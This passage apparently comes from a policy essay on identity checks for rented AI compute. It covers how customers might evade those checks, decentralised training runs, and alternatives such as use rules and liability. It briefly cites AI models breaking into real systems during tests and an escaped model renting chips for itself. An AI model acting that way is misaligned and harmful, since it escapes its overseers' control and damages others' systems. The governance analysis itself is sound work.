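Egan and Heim designed their scheme mainly to find an unknown group training a frontier model. A provider could hardly miss such a customer, but there was little evidence in 2026 that such groups exist. The year's best-known models came from companies that governments already knew about, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer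 systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Officials would have learned nothing new from checking those companies' identities. Still, a secret project might cause no incidents until it succeeded, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence against the check.

Egan and Heim also considered that an AI model spreading like a computer worm might try to rent chips for itself. They wanted providers to make sure that every customer was a legitimate legal entity. That would make renting harder for an escaped model, unless it used a stolen account.

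Identity checks are best at finding restricted foreign customers, because the restrictions depend on who the customer is. Officials and newspapers have described several suspected cases, such as Moonshot's in Thailand, though renting chips abroad was often legal before November.

A provider would have much more trouble noticing someone who adapts a published model for harm. The s1 team's 26-minute job would have looked much the same to a provider if its worked problems had been about hacking. Egan and Heim conceded that some less advanced models, which didn't need much compute, already raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons. They thought a threshold low enough to catch every such model would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful.

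Someone who misuses a chatbot through an ordinary account doesn't rent chips. The company that runs the chatbot may be able to spot the misuse, but the company that rents it the chips normally can't read the requests.

Recent official warnings are mostly about published models and ordinary accounts. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's explanation that hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to APIs, the connections through which programs send requests to models. The hacking software directs AI agents through an attack. Its makers designed it for testers who probe an organisation's defences with permission.

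The "marked rise" shows that attackers are using open models and resold access, though it isn't a count and doesn't show which did more harm. A check on large training runs would miss both, because nobody needs a large training run to use a finished model. A check on every rental, like the one the Commerce Department drafted in 2024, might help a little more, because investigators would have a name to start from if an attacker ran an open model on a rented server. But reselling weakens the case for that approach, because the person who passes a check may not be the person who uses the account.

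### What banks learned about evasion

Even a large customer can avoid notice by dividing its work. American banks have to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their deposits across accounts or days, a practice called "structuring". They had little reason to do this until the Bank of Boston was fined in 1985 and banks began to take the rule seriously. Evasion then increased, and Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. A compute rule could likewise seem to work well in its first years because enforcement was too weak to make evasion worthwhile.

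*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* uses a banking term for training runs that a developer splits between cloud companies to keep each part below a threshold. A provider can check whether several of its own accounts belong to one customer, but it can't see accounts at other providers.

Egan and Heim suggested that providers share information to close this gap. American competition law may restrict such sharing, although the authorities have said that companies may exchange information about cyber threats. Providers could also use private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists.

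Open-source developers have reason to worry about how officials would enforce a rule against splitting work to avoid the checks. In 2017 the US tax agency's inspector general reviewed a sample of cases in which agents had seized money for structuring, which means splitting cash deposits to avoid bank reporting rules. The money appeared to have come from legal sources in 91% of those cases. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A university group that combines free credits from three cloud companies could look just as suspicious as those depositors, so a fair rule would have to depend on why a customer had divided its work.

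Customers can also hide their identity by using shell companies. In 2023 Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would make shell companies less useful for this. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the register. A provider can still ask an American company who owns it, but officials have no complete federal list to check the answer against.

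Companies that own their chips don't go through a rental check. Heim and colleagues wanted to include in-house use, but a company like Meta would then be reporting on itself.

Foreign providers would be a smaller gap at first. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide could power a large training run, and that American technology companies owned most of them. But the customers who most wanted to avoid the checks would have the most reason to use foreign providers, and Heim and colleagues wrote that their scheme's success "hinges on its multilateral adoption". The United States could threaten to withhold chips from countries that refused to cooperate, though the threat would weaken as Chinese chips improved.

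Supporters reply that an imperfect check is better than relying on what AI companies choose to disclose. Heim and colleagues call compute providers a "first line of detection". Someone who evades the check may have to lie to several companies, leaving payment records and false documents that prosecutors can use. Because so few customers need frontier-scale compute, Egan and Heim thought officials could investigate some of them directly.

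This defence is reasonable for a check with a high threshold but less convincing for small rentals, because officials could not investigate every student who rents a chip. No check on training can affect a model that is already public, such as Kimi K3.

### Training over scattered machines

Checks at data centres would matter less if developers could train large models without using a data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training that one organisation coordinates across distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, from training on machines that a community contributes, with nobody in central control.

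A single company using several sites would still be easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt training run spread across a dozen sites. Each would need around 800 megawatts, so it would be an enormous data centre with an identifiable owner.

Volunteers are harder to detect, but their internet connections are slow. If they exchanged full results after every round at a typical home upload speed, training DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). They therefore train separate copies of the model for many rounds, then exchange compressed summaries of what changed.

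Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Covenant-72B*, which seems to be the largest completed training run of this kind. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. After every 30 steps, contributors compressed their results more than 146-fold and exchanged them. Anyone with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join without approval, and software tested contributions and selected which to use.

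The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described the model as one that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

The table compares such training runs with xAI's Grok-3, which took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The other figures come from the six-operations rule of thumb.

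| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 6 × 10^22 | 1/7,700 |
| Consilience 40B, first run (2025) | 2.9 × 10^23 | 1/1,600 |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1/960 |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 1/18,000 |
| *For comparison: Marin 535B, planned (2026)* | *2.5 × 10^24* | *1/190* |

Marin is an open project with ten full-time staff. Hall wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) that its largest training run began in August and would take about three months. If the run went to plan, the project used about five times as much compute as Covenant.

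Pluralis-8B is much smaller than Covenant, but it is better evidence of what ordinary people could do together. *Agora* (2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer chips, trained it over 40 days. Relative to their computing power, they processed text 63% as efficiently as a cluster of H100s in one place. By contrast, Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that a contributor to Covenant needed chips that cost about $50 an hour to rent, and that almost nobody can join on those terms. Cruz is developing a rival system that splits a single copy of the model between machines, so that each contributor needs only one chip. He stopped training his 100-billion-parameter test model after about two days to save money. By then it had been trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, far too few to make it useful.

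Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that decentralised training runs had been growing 20-fold a year, against 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. But they don't seem to have kept up that pace. If they had grown 20-fold a year from INTELLECT-1 in November 2024, they would have reached 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP by November 2026, 50 times the compute used to train Covenant. The next model from the network that hosted Covenant was smaller, with 10 billion parameters, according to dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* model card.

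Decentralised training could still grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, once had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold but below the usual American one. The machines that run Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and Epoch AI estimated that the same investment in AI could support a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its contributors, and few AI projects could pay as much. Epoch AI thought decentralised projects were unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade. Both could be right, since a model can be dangerous without being the largest of its time.

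Training this way also wastes compute. Epoch AI cites experiments in which dividing the work among eight groups of machines had the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Extending that result suggests that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre. A training run that costs $190 million in one place would then cost about $1.1 billion. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) also finds that costs rise steeply at the largest scale, and recommends chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections. Unlike checks on rentals, a chip register could also affect university laboratories that own their machines.

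Covenant used about a fortieth of the compute in Egan and Heim's suggested threshold, so it would not have faced a full check even if one cloud company had rented out all the chips. Scattered training would become a problem for their scheme only if it grew much larger or officials set a much lower threshold.

A project with nobody in charge would have no obvious applicant for a licence, so even contributors who wanted to obey the law might not know how. Covenant did have an organiser, the company Covenant AI, which officials could have asked to apply.

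### What critics would do instead

Critics of compute controls tend to prefer rules on harmful uses, better defences or liability. None of these covers every danger either.

| Danger | Identity check by a compute provider | Rules on harmful use | Stronger defences | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown group trains a frontier model | Could reveal it early, if the group rents openly | Usually apply after the harm | Reduce some kinds of harm | Works only if victims can find the group and it can pay |
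| A restricted foreign customer rents chips | Good match | Miss it if the use is ordinary | No effect on access | Little effect, since there may be no victim to sue |
| Someone adapts a published model for harm | At most, a name for a rented machine | Apply if police can find the offender | Help, whichever model the offender used | May fall on the publisher |
| Someone misuses an ordinary chatbot account | Little or no help | Apply if police can find the offender | Help | Gives the chatbot company a reason to watch |
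| A known company's model escapes during a test | Little help | Hard to apply if nobody intended harm | Help | Good match, if the company can pay |

Rules on use burden open developers least, because they punish the person who does the harm. But breaking into computers is already illegal almost everywhere, and AI-assisted attacks rose anyway. Police often can't identify the attacker, or can't arrest someone in another country. Identity checks could sometimes help police identify the attacker, so they could complement rules on use.

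Better defences are the response that best fits the recent attacks. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. Fixing them would help whether the attacker used an open model, a closed one or no AI at all, and would require nothing from people who publish models.

However, defenders have known about many of these weaknesses for years without fixing them. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, said in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could. An attacker loses little if an AI agent makes a mistake, but a hospital could lose access to its records if an automated repair went wrong. Howard's hope that open models will help defenders more than attackers therefore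 looks doubtful for now, at least in computer security.

To guard against biological weapons, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Checking the buyer is also a form of KYC, but it applies much closer to the harm than a check on compute does, and someone who only wants to train a language model never encounters it.

Liability is well suited to accidents at large AI companies. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the victim could identify the company responsible, and OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage. Liability does much less to deter an anonymous attacker or a developer with no money.

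Legal liability could burden open developers more than an identity check would if it made them responsible for other people's versions of their models, as they feared California's S.B. 1047 would. A rule that held people liable only for their own use of a model would avoid this problem, but victims would still have to identify who had used the model.
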